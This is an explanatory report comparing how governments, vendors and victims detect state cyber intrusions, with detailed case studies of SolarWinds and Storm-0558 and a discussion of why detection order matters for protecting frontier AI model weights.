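# Who detects sophisticated state intrusions first: governments, vendors or victims

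## What does it mean to detect a state intrusion first?

A state intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer network by a government, or by hackers working on its behalf. Most of the famous ones are espionage. The intruders want to read email, copy documents or keep access to a network for later use, all of which is easier if nobody notices them. The victim is the organisation whose network, accounts or data they get into, such as a company, a university or, quite often, a government department.

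Other organisations may notice an intrusion before the victim does. Security companies sell monitoring, investigation and threat research. Technology suppliers make the software, equipment and cloud services that the victim uses. ("Vendor" covers both kinds of firm where the difference does not matter.) Intelligence services and police forces may be watching the hackers themselves.

When a state intrusion becomes public, somebody usually gets credit for detecting it, but "detecting" can mean several things. It might mean that an employee noticed a strange login, that a team worked out what the login was, or that an agency knew which country's hackers were responsible. These can happen months apart and in different organizations.

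### Five moments

An intrusion comes to light in stages, and it helps to keep five of them apart:

1. First signal: someone notices something anomalous that later proves to be part of the intrusion.
2. Recognition: someone understands that the signal is an intrusion, and roughly what kind.
3. Attribution: someone ties the intrusion to a particular state.
4. Victim notification: someone tells the victim that hackers have broken in, or may have.
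5. Public disclosure: someone makes the intrusion public.

The order can vary. An intelligence service that already tracks a hacking group may know which state is responsible before it identifies any victims. A victim that works everything out itself does not need to be notified.

In an invented example, an administrator at a company that designs ferries sees a backup account log in on a Sunday night in March, assumes a colleague forgot to mention some maintenance, and resets the password. In May a security company cleaning up a break-in at a port finds ferry drawings among the files the intruders left behind. The drawings cannot have come from the port, so the security company realises that the same spies have also stolen from a ship designer somewhere. In June an intelligence service that has been reading the hackers' messages matches the server they used to a military unit, and tells nobody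 outside its government. In July the company that hosts the ferry designer's email finds that server's address in its login records and warns the designer. In September a newspaper prints the story.

The administrator was the first to notice a signal, the security company to recognize the intrusion, the intelligence service to attribute it, the email host to send a notification and the newspaper to disclose it. Three of these five could honestly claim to have detected the intrusion first.

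The administrator's claim is the weakest, and similar claims turn up after nearly every large case. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the same gap in its definitions. It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, such as a power failure. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks law or security policy. According to the guidance, it often takes additional analysis to establish that an adverse event is an incident. A large network produces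 events constantly, so anyone who searches old records knowing what to look for will probably find a first signal. The date of that signal therefore shows how early somebody could have known about the intrusion, but nobody can act on it deliberately until somebody recognises it.

Attribution is less closely connected to the rest, because a victim can throw an intruder out without learning who it was. Rid and Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that "attribution is what states make of it". They reject the common view that it is a technical problem that is either solvable or not, depending mainly on the forensic evidence. If they are right, two organisations with the same evidence can identify the intruder on very different dates, and one of them may never try.

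Notification often fails in practice, though it looks like the simplest of the five. For *Improving Private Sector Cyber Victim Notification and Support*, a Microsoft-funded study, Knake (2025) convened cloud companies and others to find out why. They mostly agreed that sending the message is easy. The recipient then has to notice it among many others, believe it, and know what to do about it. Criminals send fake break-in warnings as bait, so people who have learned to distrust such messages distrust the real ones too. When Chinese hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 stole officials' email from its cloud in 2023, some victims took the company's warnings for spam, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts. The problem is worst for individuals and small firms. For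 large customers, Knake reports, a phone call from the supplier's salesperson can work well because the two already know each other.

Some victims also learn of an intrusion from the attacker. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that this happened in 14% of the investigations the security company carried out in 2025, and in 44% of those involving ransomware. The ransomware figure is higher because extortionists have to contact their victims to demand payment. Spies have no such reason to make contact, so victims of state intrusions can seldom count on learning about them this way.

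Public disclosure is the best-documented moment, but probably the weakest guide to who knew first. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) on cyber incidents, federal responders generally defer to the affected organisation on informing the public. Vendors have a commercial reason to publish what they find, while intelligence services have strong reasons to keep quiet, because an announcement may show the hackers how they were being watched. The public record therefore probably undercounts cases where a government knew first, though nobody outside government can say by how much.

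### What each party can observe

The victim has its own telemetry, the logs and other records that its systems produce. It also has context that outsiders lack. An outsider cannot tell whether a login from Lisbon is suspicious, but a colleague may know that the account's owner is in hospital in Leeds.

Telemetry has gaps, however, and capable intruders look for them. Most monitoring software runs on laptops and servers. It often cannot run on firewalls and other "edge" devices that connect a network to the internet, or on hypervisors, the software that lets one physical machine host many virtual ones. Mandiant warns that intruders who control a hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's entire disk without logging in to that machine or setting off its alarms. Logs can also expire before the victim finds the intrusion. Dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection,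 averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. A victim that keeps logs for 90 days and finds BRICKSTORM after 393 will have deleted the record of the break-in about ten months earlier, if the intruders had not already wiped it. Such a victim may be the first to recognise the intrusion and still be unable to establish how it began or what the intruders took.

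A technology supplier sees only part of each customer's activity, but it can compare many customers. An odd login that looks like noise at one organisation becomes a pattern when it appears at twenty, from the same server, and only the company that runs the service can see all twenty. In the Storm-0558 case, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. However, a supplier may not be free to share what it sees. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that legal and contractual limits restricted what Microsoft could give the government about its customers without their consent. A supplier also sees only its own product, so a company that hosts a customer's email cannot see what happens on that customer's firewall.

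Security companies look into their clients' networks, sometimes continuously and sometimes only after a client has called for help. Their particular strength is connecting cases. An investigator who has seen an unusual tool at one client will recognise it at the next, and can then go threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders without waiting for an alert. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the longer edition of the same annual report, says that Google's threat intelligence group, which works with Mandiant, opened files on 83 campaigns across 73 countries in 2025. A campaign here is a set of intrusions at several targets in pursuit of one objective. Mandiant had investigated incidents in 35 of the 83, so client work supplied only part of the information. A security company may still have no view of an organisation that neither employs it nor resembles its clients.

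Governments can see their own networks, as any network owner can. Unlike other owners, they also gather intelligence from the attackers' people, networks or rented servers. They do this through secret work abroad and through ordinary legal process, as when American authorities obtained a copy of the disk from a server that Storm-0558 had rented from a US company. This intelligence can reveal an intrusion that left no visible trace in the victim's logs. But a government can also know of an operation without knowing the target, or see a list of stolen files without knowing whose they are.

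Even a capable intelligence service does not see everything that crosses a country's networks. For example, US law allows the National Security Agency, the country's main electronic intelligence service, to collect only abroad, according to Michigan Public's *After A Major Hack, U.S. Looks To Fix A Cyber 'Blind Spot'*.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process* reports that, according to FBI staff, the bureau and its partner agencies typically identify victims during their own investigations, and many victims, most of them companies or other organisations, do not know of the intrusion until the FBI tells them. This is decent evidence that governments, seeing intrusions from the attacker's side, often know first. It does not show how often, because FBI agents describe the cases that reach the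 FBI, which exclude companies that find and remove an intruder without telling anyone. The auditors also found the bureau's tracking data too incomplete to determine whether all victims were being notified.

A government that detects an intrusion first may delay telling the victim. FBI policy was to notify victims in good time to the extent that this did not interfere with investigations or endanger intelligence sources and methods, though agents had to consider notifying victims even if this did some harm to an investigation. Some warnings went out late because another agency had identified the victims and the FBI had to protect their identities.

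### Governments in two roles

"The government detected it" is ambiguous in an important way, because governments own enormous networks that foreign spies constantly attack. When a foreign ministry's security staff find an intruder in the ministry's email, the government has detected the intrusion as its victim. Its role is different when a counter-intelligence service learns from a foreign source that spies are inside a shipping company, because the company is the victim.

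American policy explicitly separates a federal agency's role as a victim from the government's other roles in a cyber incident. The White House directive gave federal agencies three jobs in any incident: investigation, including attribution and the search for further victims; technical help to the victim; and intelligence support. The FBI leads the investigation of significant incidents, the Department of Homeland Security oversees technical help, and the Director of National Intelligence oversees intelligence support. An agency that is itself the victim is also responsible for managing the damage to its own operations, customers and staff. The directive covers response, but the same distinction applies to detection, because the staff of a breached department and the officers of an intelligence service start from different evidence.

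This report classifies each case by the detector's role, regardless of who employs the detector. A government department that finds spies in its own systems therefore counts as a victim, while an intelligence or law enforcement body that learns of an intrusion into someone else's network counts as a government detector.

The same rule settles some awkward cases among companies. FireEye, the security company that uncovered the SolarWinds compromise, found the intruders in its own network, so it counts as a victim. A cloud company counts as a technology supplier when it spots hackers in a customer's mailbox, and as a victim when it spots them in its own executives' mailboxes. The hardest case is probably the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American civilian cyber defence agency, which on request sends threat hunters into other departments' networks. Although the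 hunters are outsiders to the department, they use its telemetry and work on government systems, so what they find there counts as detection by the government as network owner.

This report counts a ministry that detects a break-in to its own email as a victim, not as a government, because the aim is to judge whether a government would learn of a break-in at a private company before the company did. An agency's record of spotting intrusions into other people's networks is much better evidence of that than a ministry's skill at watching its own email. The rule would be unfair to governments if the aim were to give credit, since public servants did the detecting either way.

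### Why the order matters for model weights

The private company that matters most for this question is a frontier AI developer, which trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A thief would most want its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

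AI model weights are the product of very large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief who obtains them can exploit them directly, as *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, points out. They are also unusually compact for something so expensive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital artefact that a company can keep in one place and guard, but a thief can also take all of them at once.

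The order of discovery matters partly because the owner of a stolen AI model still has the original. The model answers its users as before, and nothing is missing, so someone has to detect the copying, or find the copy or news of it elsewhere.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of an AI model's weights. When Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to get into Microsoft's email service, Microsoft could invalidate the key so that it no longer gave access to mailboxes. A stolen password can be changed in the same way. A developer can't disable stolen weights, because running them requires nothing further from the developer. Detecting the theft during the copying can save the model. Detecting it a week later can still help the developer close the hole and protect its next model, and can give a government time to prepare for a rival that has this one, but it can't undo the theft.

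The public does not know how often hostile actors have tried to obtain AI companies' model weights. CFi.CN's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a news brief of 1 October, reports that the American congressman Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI asking for everything they knew about such attempts.

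## Who discovered the SolarWinds intrusion, and who had already seen signs of it?

FireEye, an American security company, uncovered the SolarWinds intrusion in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. At least two other security companies and the US Justice Department had seen signs of the same operation earlier that year, and the Justice Department had asked SolarWinds for help.

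### The attack

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that lets administrators monitor every server, firewall and printer on a network from one screen. Orion needs broad privileges to do this, so a hacker who controls it can reach almost everything else on the network. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got control of it by tampering with an update, which customers then installed.

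The hackers had been inside SolarWinds' network since at least January 2019, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, which accused the company of misleading investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the suit in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, so the complaint's account never went to trial, though it quotes many internal emails and messages. In the autumn of 2019 the hackers slipped harmless code into Orion to see whether anyone would notice. Nobody did, and in February 2020 they began inserting a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an outsider send commands to the machine it runs on. They inserted it during the "build", the step that turns source code into the program customers run. The source code stayed clean, and SolarWinds put its own digital signature on the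 tampered product.

SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told the American public radio network NPR, for its investigation *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, that about 18,000 customers may have downloaded the backdoored Orion update between March and June 2020. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks, which made it hard to connect with the update. It then looked for security software, disabled some of it, and contacted the hackers in traffic that imitated Orion's own.

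The hackers went further in only a small share of these networks. By February 2021 the White House had counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies where this had happened, according to testimony at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021). The hackers stole passwords and login tokens from these victims and used them to read email and documents as an employee would. Once they could log in normally, they often deleted the backdoor.

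### The second phone

In late November 2020, FireEye's security team received an alert that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account to receive login codes. Such alerts are common whenever a popular new phone comes out, and this one would have been easy to ignore. But a new member of the team checked with the account's owner, a salesman, who said the phone wasn't his, Michigan Public reported. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two House committees that this was how the company knew an outsider had got in. By then the intruders had been in its network for several months, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. They might spend three hours in it one day and then stay away for a week.

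Mandia had investigated break-ins for the US Air Force in the 1990s, and his first briefing reminded him of hackers he had then associated with Russian foreign intelligence. Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021) recounts that he went to Fort Meade in Maryland just before Thanksgiving to tell the National Security Agency (NSA) about the breach. He was sure that FireEye was not the first victim, but he had heard nothing from anyone else.

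General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, later said that this visit helped the agency uncover key technical details, and that its own hunters found the novel malware and ended the campaign. Mandia, however, testified that FireEye's staff found the backdoor in Orion. The two men may have meant different malicious programs, or the teams may have worked in parallel, but either way FireEye warned the NSA.

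FireEye announced on 8 December that a state had probably broken into its network and stolen the tools FireEye used to test clients' defences. It still did not know how the hackers had got in. More than 100 employees worked on the case. Once they had run out of other leads, the earliest trace they had was on a server running Orion, so they examined the software itself, which Mandia told the senators "was the last place you'd look for an intrusion". The Orion update contained 18,000 files, of which 3,500 were executable, and more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions for a processor. Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) quotes a FireEye executive who said the search covered 50,000 lines of source code, presumably the same material in a more readable form.

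FireEye told SolarWinds what it had found on Saturday 12 December and published the details the next day, partly because reporters already had the story. The details included technical signs that other organisations could search for. News also broke on the 13th that the hackers had read email at the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). By the 14th CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, had ordered every federal agency to disconnect the affected Orion products.

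### The earlier signals

The Justice Department noticed the backdoor's activity more than six months before FireEye identified the backdoor. Wired reported this in 2023, and Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) quotes the central passage. In late May 2020, the department was running a trial copy of Orion when someone noticed the server communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department called in Mandiant, FireEye's investigations arm, and also Microsoft, though Wired could not establish why Microsoft was involved. The investigators suspected that hackers had broken into the server directly, perhaps through a flaw in Orion, and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers could not find a flaw. The investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating in July without resolving the question, and the department bought Orion a month later.

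Wired relied on anonymous sources, but the SEC's complaint gives much the same account from inside SolarWinds. It refers to the agency only as "Agency A", although "DOJ" appears in testimony it quotes. SolarWinds' staff traced the odd traffic to a component called the BusinessLayer, where FireEye later found the backdoor. They saw that the software was trying to send out information about the agency's network, and that the attackers were imitating SolarWinds' own protocols. In June one employee worried in a message that there might be "other cases like this but unnoticed".

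SolarWinds was looking at the right component in June but missed the backdoor, probably because the hackers had tampered with the build. The source code was clean, so an engineer reading it would have found nothing wrong. FireEye found the backdoor by taking apart the finished product that customers had installed.

The Justice Department gave a later date in January 2021, when it said that it had learned of "previously unknown malicious activity" on 24 December 2020 and that the hackers had got into about 3% of its Microsoft email accounts, according to Fortune's *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack* (2021). The department could have seen strange traffic from a server in May and learned only in December that hackers were reading its email, so the two dates need not conflict, although Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in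 May 2020’* treats them as contradictory. Still, anyone relying on the January statement alone would have dated the department's first signal seven months too late.

Volexity, a small security company near Washington, had been fighting the same hackers for even longer. It removed them from an American think tank's network in late 2019, and found that they had been there undetected for years. They returned through a flaw in the think tank's Microsoft email software, and then a third time, in July 2020, through SolarWinds, according to Bloomberg News' *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank*. Volexity's founder, Steven Adair, told NPR that his team had suspected a bad SolarWinds update. They cleaned the network but did not approach SolarWinds or the government, because they did not think they had enough evidence. Some evidence had already been lost because the affected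 machines had restarted several times before Volexity's investigators arrived, wiping their memory, according to the company's write-up, which a reader quotes beneath Schneier on Security's post. Adair's team realised who they had been dealing with only after FireEye's announcement, according to *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months*, a news report published about a week later.

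In October 2020, the security company Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. Ramakrishna, who became SolarWinds' chief executive in January 2021, told NPR that the two companies had investigated together but could not identify an attack through the update.

The SEC gives a much less flattering account, involving a "Cybersecurity Firm B" that is probably Palo Alto Networks, since the month and circumstances match. SolarWinds' security staff soon noticed that the firm's case resembled the Justice Department's. In both, the BusinessLayer had contacted outside websites it had no reason to contact. On a call on 5 November, the firm asked whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion behave like this. An employee said no, and messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." The firm wrote afterwards that it seemed to be dealing with an unknown vulnerability, and strongly encouraged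 SolarWinds to treat this as an outside attack.

### Why nobody joined the signals

Each of these organisations had some reason to think its case was isolated. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the hackers set up separate internet addresses for each victim, which made the cases hard to connect. Mandia showed the addresses used against FireEye to Microsoft and the intelligence agencies, and nobody had seen them before. The most useful link between the victims was Orion, a signed product from an established supplier.

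Microsoft runs email for many of the victims and eventually identified about 60 of them, but its president, Brad Smith, testified that it first heard about the campaign from FireEye. He said Microsoft could see the hackers only when they moved from a customer's own servers into its cloud. FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant worked for many clients, but it did not uncover the campaign when it worked on an infected Orion server at the Justice Department, half a year before FireEye analyzed one.

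Nobody was obliged to share what they knew. FireEye disclosed its own breach even though its lawyers had advised that it had no legal duty to do so at the time. Volexity didn't share its tentative suspicion, which is understandable because a small company needs to be sure before it accuses a large supplier of shipping a backdoor.

SolarWinds, by contrast, had reports from two customers about the same component. Its incident plan rated incidents from 0 to 3, and an attack that affected several customers should have scored at least 2, which meant telling the chief executive. According to the SEC, staff scored both cases 0, treating each as one customer's problem even after they noticed the resemblance. When FireEye sent the decompiled code in December, SolarWinds' head of security linked it to both earlier cases almost immediately.

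Honesty with Firm B might have exposed the operation sooner, but the gain would have been fairly small, because the email comparing the two cases reached the head of security on 16 October, only eight weeks before FireEye's call. Solving the Justice Department case in June would have saved about six months, but someone would have had to take apart the finished product because of one odd server, and nobody had yet thought that worth doing.

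### Who was first at each stage

The table lists the earliest known party at each of the five moments. Recognition has two rows because several people realized that hackers had broken into one network well before anyone realized that the update was the cause.

| Moment | Who | Role | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | Justice Department | Victim | Late May 2020 |
| Recognition of a break-in at one Orion user | Volexity; the Justice Department's investigators at least suspected one | Security company; victim with outside help | By July 2020 |
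| Recognition that the update carried a backdoor | FireEye | Victim | By 12 December 2020 |
| Attribution to Russia | Mandia, as a private suspicion; the US government, formally | Victim; government | November 2020; April 2021 |
| Victim notification | FireEye, to SolarWinds | Victim telling its supplier | 12 December 2020 |
| Public disclosure | FireEye | Victim | 8 and 13 December 2020 |

Volexity was already removing these hackers from the think tank by late 2019, before the tampered update existed. The first row would move back to that date if it covered everything the hackers did.

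In this case, a government acted as an outsider only in attributing the intrusion. The United States formally blamed Russia's SVR in April 2021, according to NYU's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures*. Russia denied involvement. FireEye's first report had labelled the hackers UNC2452, a neutral name, and a note added to it in May 2022 merged that label with APT29, the industry's name for a Russian state group. FireEye had recognised the intrusion first, and its chief executive had suspected Russia within days, but the company made the link in its own records about a year after the government did.

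Some government agencies may have had early signals that they never published, so the table may understate what they knew. Senator Susan Collins asked Mandia whether officials would still be unaware of the operation without FireEye. He thought they would have uncovered it over time, and added that "nobody was surprised" when he described it to them, because people had sensed that something was wrong on certain networks. But he gave no dates or names, and said he did not know whether any agency had acted.

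FireEye was an unusual victim because it investigates break-ins for a living and had recording tools in place before the hackers arrived. It could also put more than 100 investigators on a single case for weeks, which few clients would pay for. The other victims known to have noticed something themselves are the Justice Department, which needed help, and Firm B, another security company. According to Mandia, most of the rest had no idea until law enforcement or a business partner told them. SolarWinds therefore suggests that a victim with a security company's staff and habits can detect a state intrusion, but it is poor evidence that ordinary victims do. A frontier AI developer would have to build something similar to FireEye's capabilities before it could expect the same result.

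Even after the discovery, news of the intrusion reached some victims slowly. Microsoft warned each affected customer, but its federal contracts prohibited it from telling one part of the government that hackers had broken into another, so its staff had to ask each agency to pass the news on.

### Would domestic surveillance have caught it?

On 25 March 2021 Nakasone gave the Senate Armed Services Committee an explanation for the government's failure to detect the intrusion. Foreign hackers know that the NSA may collect intelligence only abroad, so they work through American servers and internet providers. "We can't see all of the dots," he said. The SolarWinds hackers had rented servers from the American companies Amazon and GoDaddy. If the NSA sees suspicious traffic entering the country, it can alert the FBI, which can then seek a court's permission and consult the company under attack.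 Michigan Public reports that this can take days, and a skilled hacker may have finished by then.

The limit is real, and the hackers probably understood it. Smith told the senators that their choice of American servers looked like an IQ test they had passed. But there is a simpler explanation. FireEye found that the hackers mainly used addresses in the same country as each victim, and some of the victims were in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Local addresses would have helped them blend in with a victim's normal traffic in any country, and Kurtz gave this reason for their use of American servers. So they might well have rented American servers even if the NSA had been free to monitor them.

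The best case for wider NSA powers is that the agency could have kept tracking a Russian operative who connected from abroad to a server in America. That would have required the NSA to be tracking the operative abroad already, and Nakasone's testimony, as reported, does not suggest that it was. The hackers spent more than a year preparing inside SolarWinds, and critics told NPR that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command should have seen signs of this in the foreign networks they are allowed to monitor. The intelligence agencies' failure to recognise FireEye's addresses is consistent with the NSA's lack of access to domestic networks, but also with the hackers setting up new addresses for each target.

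The federal government's own networks are a better test of whether more surveillance would have helped, because no privacy law stopped officials from watching them. Hackers got into at least nine agencies, including CISA, NPR reports. Civilian agencies had a monitoring system called Einstein, but it detected only known threats and did not inspect software updates, according to Christopher Krebs, who had run CISA. The Justice Department saw the backdoor's traffic, investigated it with expert help and then bought the product. More domestic surveillance would have given the government many more such observations, but from companies whose normal traffic it knew far less well. It probably would not have caught this intrusion much sooner, although it might have helped to trace the hackers' servers once someone knew what to look for.

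The NSA did much better once it had a lead. According to Nakasone, FireEye's tip shortened the campaign and prevented deeper break-ins. This suggests that the government could have gained more from hearing early about half-understood cases than from watching more traffic. Glenn Gerstell, a former top lawyer at the NSA, proposed a centre where the NSA, the FBI and CISA would work with companies in real time. The Biden administration also wanted better information sharing, and said it was not seeking new domestic surveillance powers.

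Senator Ron Wyden thought agencies had overlooked a more basic precaution. The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact the hackers. Ramakrishna confirmed that Orion could do its normal work without the internet. Mandia doubted the value of firewalls as a general defence, because his staff stage more than 600 mock attacks a year and a firewall has never stopped one. Wyden and Mandia can both be right, since cutting Orion off from the internet would have defeated this backdoor, but as many as 30% of the campaign's victims were not hacked through SolarWinds, according to press reports cited at the hearing.

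## Why did the State Department find Storm-0558 before Microsoft did?

The State Department found the Storm-0558 intrusion in June 2023 because it had paid for detailed logs of access to its mailboxes and written its own rule for searching them. Microsoft ran the email service, but its servers checked only whether credentials were valid, and the hackers had forged credentials that passed. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the department.

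As with SolarWinds, a victim detected the intrusion first. The State Department is part of a government, but it was monitoring its own mailboxes and, as far as anyone has disclosed, had no intelligence about the hackers. The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed the NSA and the FBI and describes no warning from either before the department's own alert. Many of the Board's footnotes are anonymised, so a secret tip is possible, but the known facts explain the detection without one.

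### What the hackers took

The Chinese hackers read email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts connected with them, at least 391 of which were in the United States. They got into the mailboxes of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Don Bacon, a congressman who sits on the House Armed Services Committee. The organisations outside the United States included four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and they had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

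According to the Board, the intruders could have opened essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft believes they held back because each extra mailbox raised the risk of detection. If so, their restraint helped them, because unusual activity in a few hundred mailboxes is very hard to notice among the accounts of more than a billion customers.

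### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, an identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the person to other services. The system signs the token with a private key, a secret number that only Microsoft should hold. The mail server checks the signature against a matching public key, as Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) explains. Anyone who obtains the private key can forge a token in any user's name, and the server will accept it without the user's password.

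Microsoft kept separate keys for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for the enterprise accounts of companies and governments. Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still in use.

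A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. It opened the State Department's because Microsoft's developers misunderstood what their software library checked, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and enterprise accounts in one place, to help customers whose applications served both. Applications then had to check that the signature was genuine and that the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft's standard software library did only the first check, but the email developers assumed it did both when they adopted the shared list in 2022.

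Microsoft does not know when the hackers discovered this flaw, but suspects they found it by trial and error in test accounts. By Microsoft's dates, the key could not have opened enterprise mailboxes this way before 2022. Microsoft's leading theory is that the hackers already had the key in 2021. If so, it later became much more powerful through no effort of their own.

### Big Yellow Taxi

The State Department's security team relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens items in a mailbox and which application they use. Microsoft supplied it only to customers who bought a premium auditing service. The department had it through the G5 licence, Microsoft's top package for government agencies.

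The team had listed every application that accessed the department's mailboxes and worked out how each normally behaved. It then wrote rules to raise an alert when something departed from that baseline. One of these rules, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts on 16 June 2023. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory that does not name the department, describes the anomaly as mailbox access under application identifiers the affected agency did not expect.

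The hackers' forged tokens made them look like the right users, but their software still looked different from the software those users normally ran. The department's rule caught this difference without anyone knowing that a key was missing or that tokens could be forged. Microsoft describes Storm-0558 as keenly aware of its targets' logging policies, but CISA later re-enacted the email theft with its own tokens and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving MailItemsAccessed records.

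The alert was still easy to dismiss. Big Yellow Taxi had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal. The team rated it a moderate event. It was also the Friday before a holiday weekend, but the analysts contacted Microsoft that day and worked through the weekend.

To detect the intrusion, the State Department needed rules for analysing the log as well as the log itself. Those rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had the log, and heard that few organisations with access to it analysed it in detail because of its volume. A small organisation with the same licence would probably have stored the evidence without examining it.

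The Board credits the discovery to the department's own rule and an analyst in its security centre, although CISA's threat hunters were already working on the department's network when the alert came. They were there on a routine visit that the department had requested, and they soon switched to helping with the response.

The department's staff also knew what the targeted people did, so they quickly saw that the first accounts belonged to officials supporting Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing, which ran from 16 to 21 June. Microsoft could see whose mailboxes the hackers had opened, but it would have found it much harder to work out why those people mattered that week.

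### Why Microsoft missed it

Microsoft had information that could have exposed the forgery, because it issues the genuine tokens and any token it never issued must be false. But no automatic system was comparing the tokens in use with its records of tokens issued. Its analysts made the comparison by hand, days after the State Department's call, and found that the hackers' credentials matched nothing in those records.

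Other cloud companies had built checks for forged tokens. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, and can then refuse any token that is not there. Some providers put private details into their tokens, so they can detect forgeries that lack them. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the intrusion itself if it had been looking for tokens that didn't match the way it made them.

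Microsoft also had reason to expect an attack of this kind. Google's researchers have linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, in which the hackers looked for the code and keys behind account logins. Google rebuilt its identity system afterwards, and the Board thought Microsoft had done too little to modernise its own.

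In June 2024, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, criticised Microsoft for leaving the discovery to a customer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered, "That's the way it should work," and said that no single organisation can see everything, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US lawmakers grill Microsoft president over China ties, hacks*. Thompson replied that finding the culprits was not the government's job.

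Smith has a point in general, since customers have context that a supplier lacks. But his defence is weak here, because only Microsoft could check the decisive fact, that it had never issued these tokens. Almost none of the other affected customers could have done what the State Department did, because Microsoft charged extra for the log.

It is less clear how difficult the attack was to detect. At the same hearing, committee chairman Mark Green called the intrusion unsophisticated and said basic precautions would have prevented it (House Committee on Homeland Security, *A Cascade of Security Failures*, 2025). The FBI and CISA assessed the hackers as highly sophisticated, particularly in their knowledge of identity systems. Both assessments can be true, because it takes expertise to steal a signing key and find out what it opens, but replacing a seven-year-old key is routine maintenance.

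Microsoft opened its first detailed post on the case by describing a campaign that "we've detected and mitigated", which wrongly suggests that Microsoft found the intrusion first. Later in the post, it acknowledged that a customer had reported the anomaly on 16 June.

### How the warning travelled

Microsoft at first treated the State Department's report as an ordinary case and assumed that the hackers had stolen genuine tokens, probably with malware on the department's own devices. It quickly recognised the hackers as Storm-0558 from the servers they were using, but it took much longer to work out what they had done.

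By Monday 19 June, the State Department, with help from Microsoft, CISA and the NSA, had confirmed that hackers were in six of its accounts. It later found seven more. On 19 June, Microsoft also told an organisation in Britain that it was a victim.

On 21 June the government obtained its copy of the disk from the hackers' rented server. The State Department notified the FBI's Washington field office that day, and the bureau received the disk's contents. The disk revealed a compromised State Department account that the department's own investigation had missed. It was the main evidence the government contributed from the hackers' side, and it came five days after the department had raised the alert.

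Microsoft notified the Commerce Department on 23 June, a week after hearing from State, and Commerce immediately called CISA. On 26 June, Microsoft's analysts realised that the tokens were forgeries signed with the old consumer key. They worked overnight, and on 27 June, eleven days after the State Department's call, the company gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in its most senior executives and its board.

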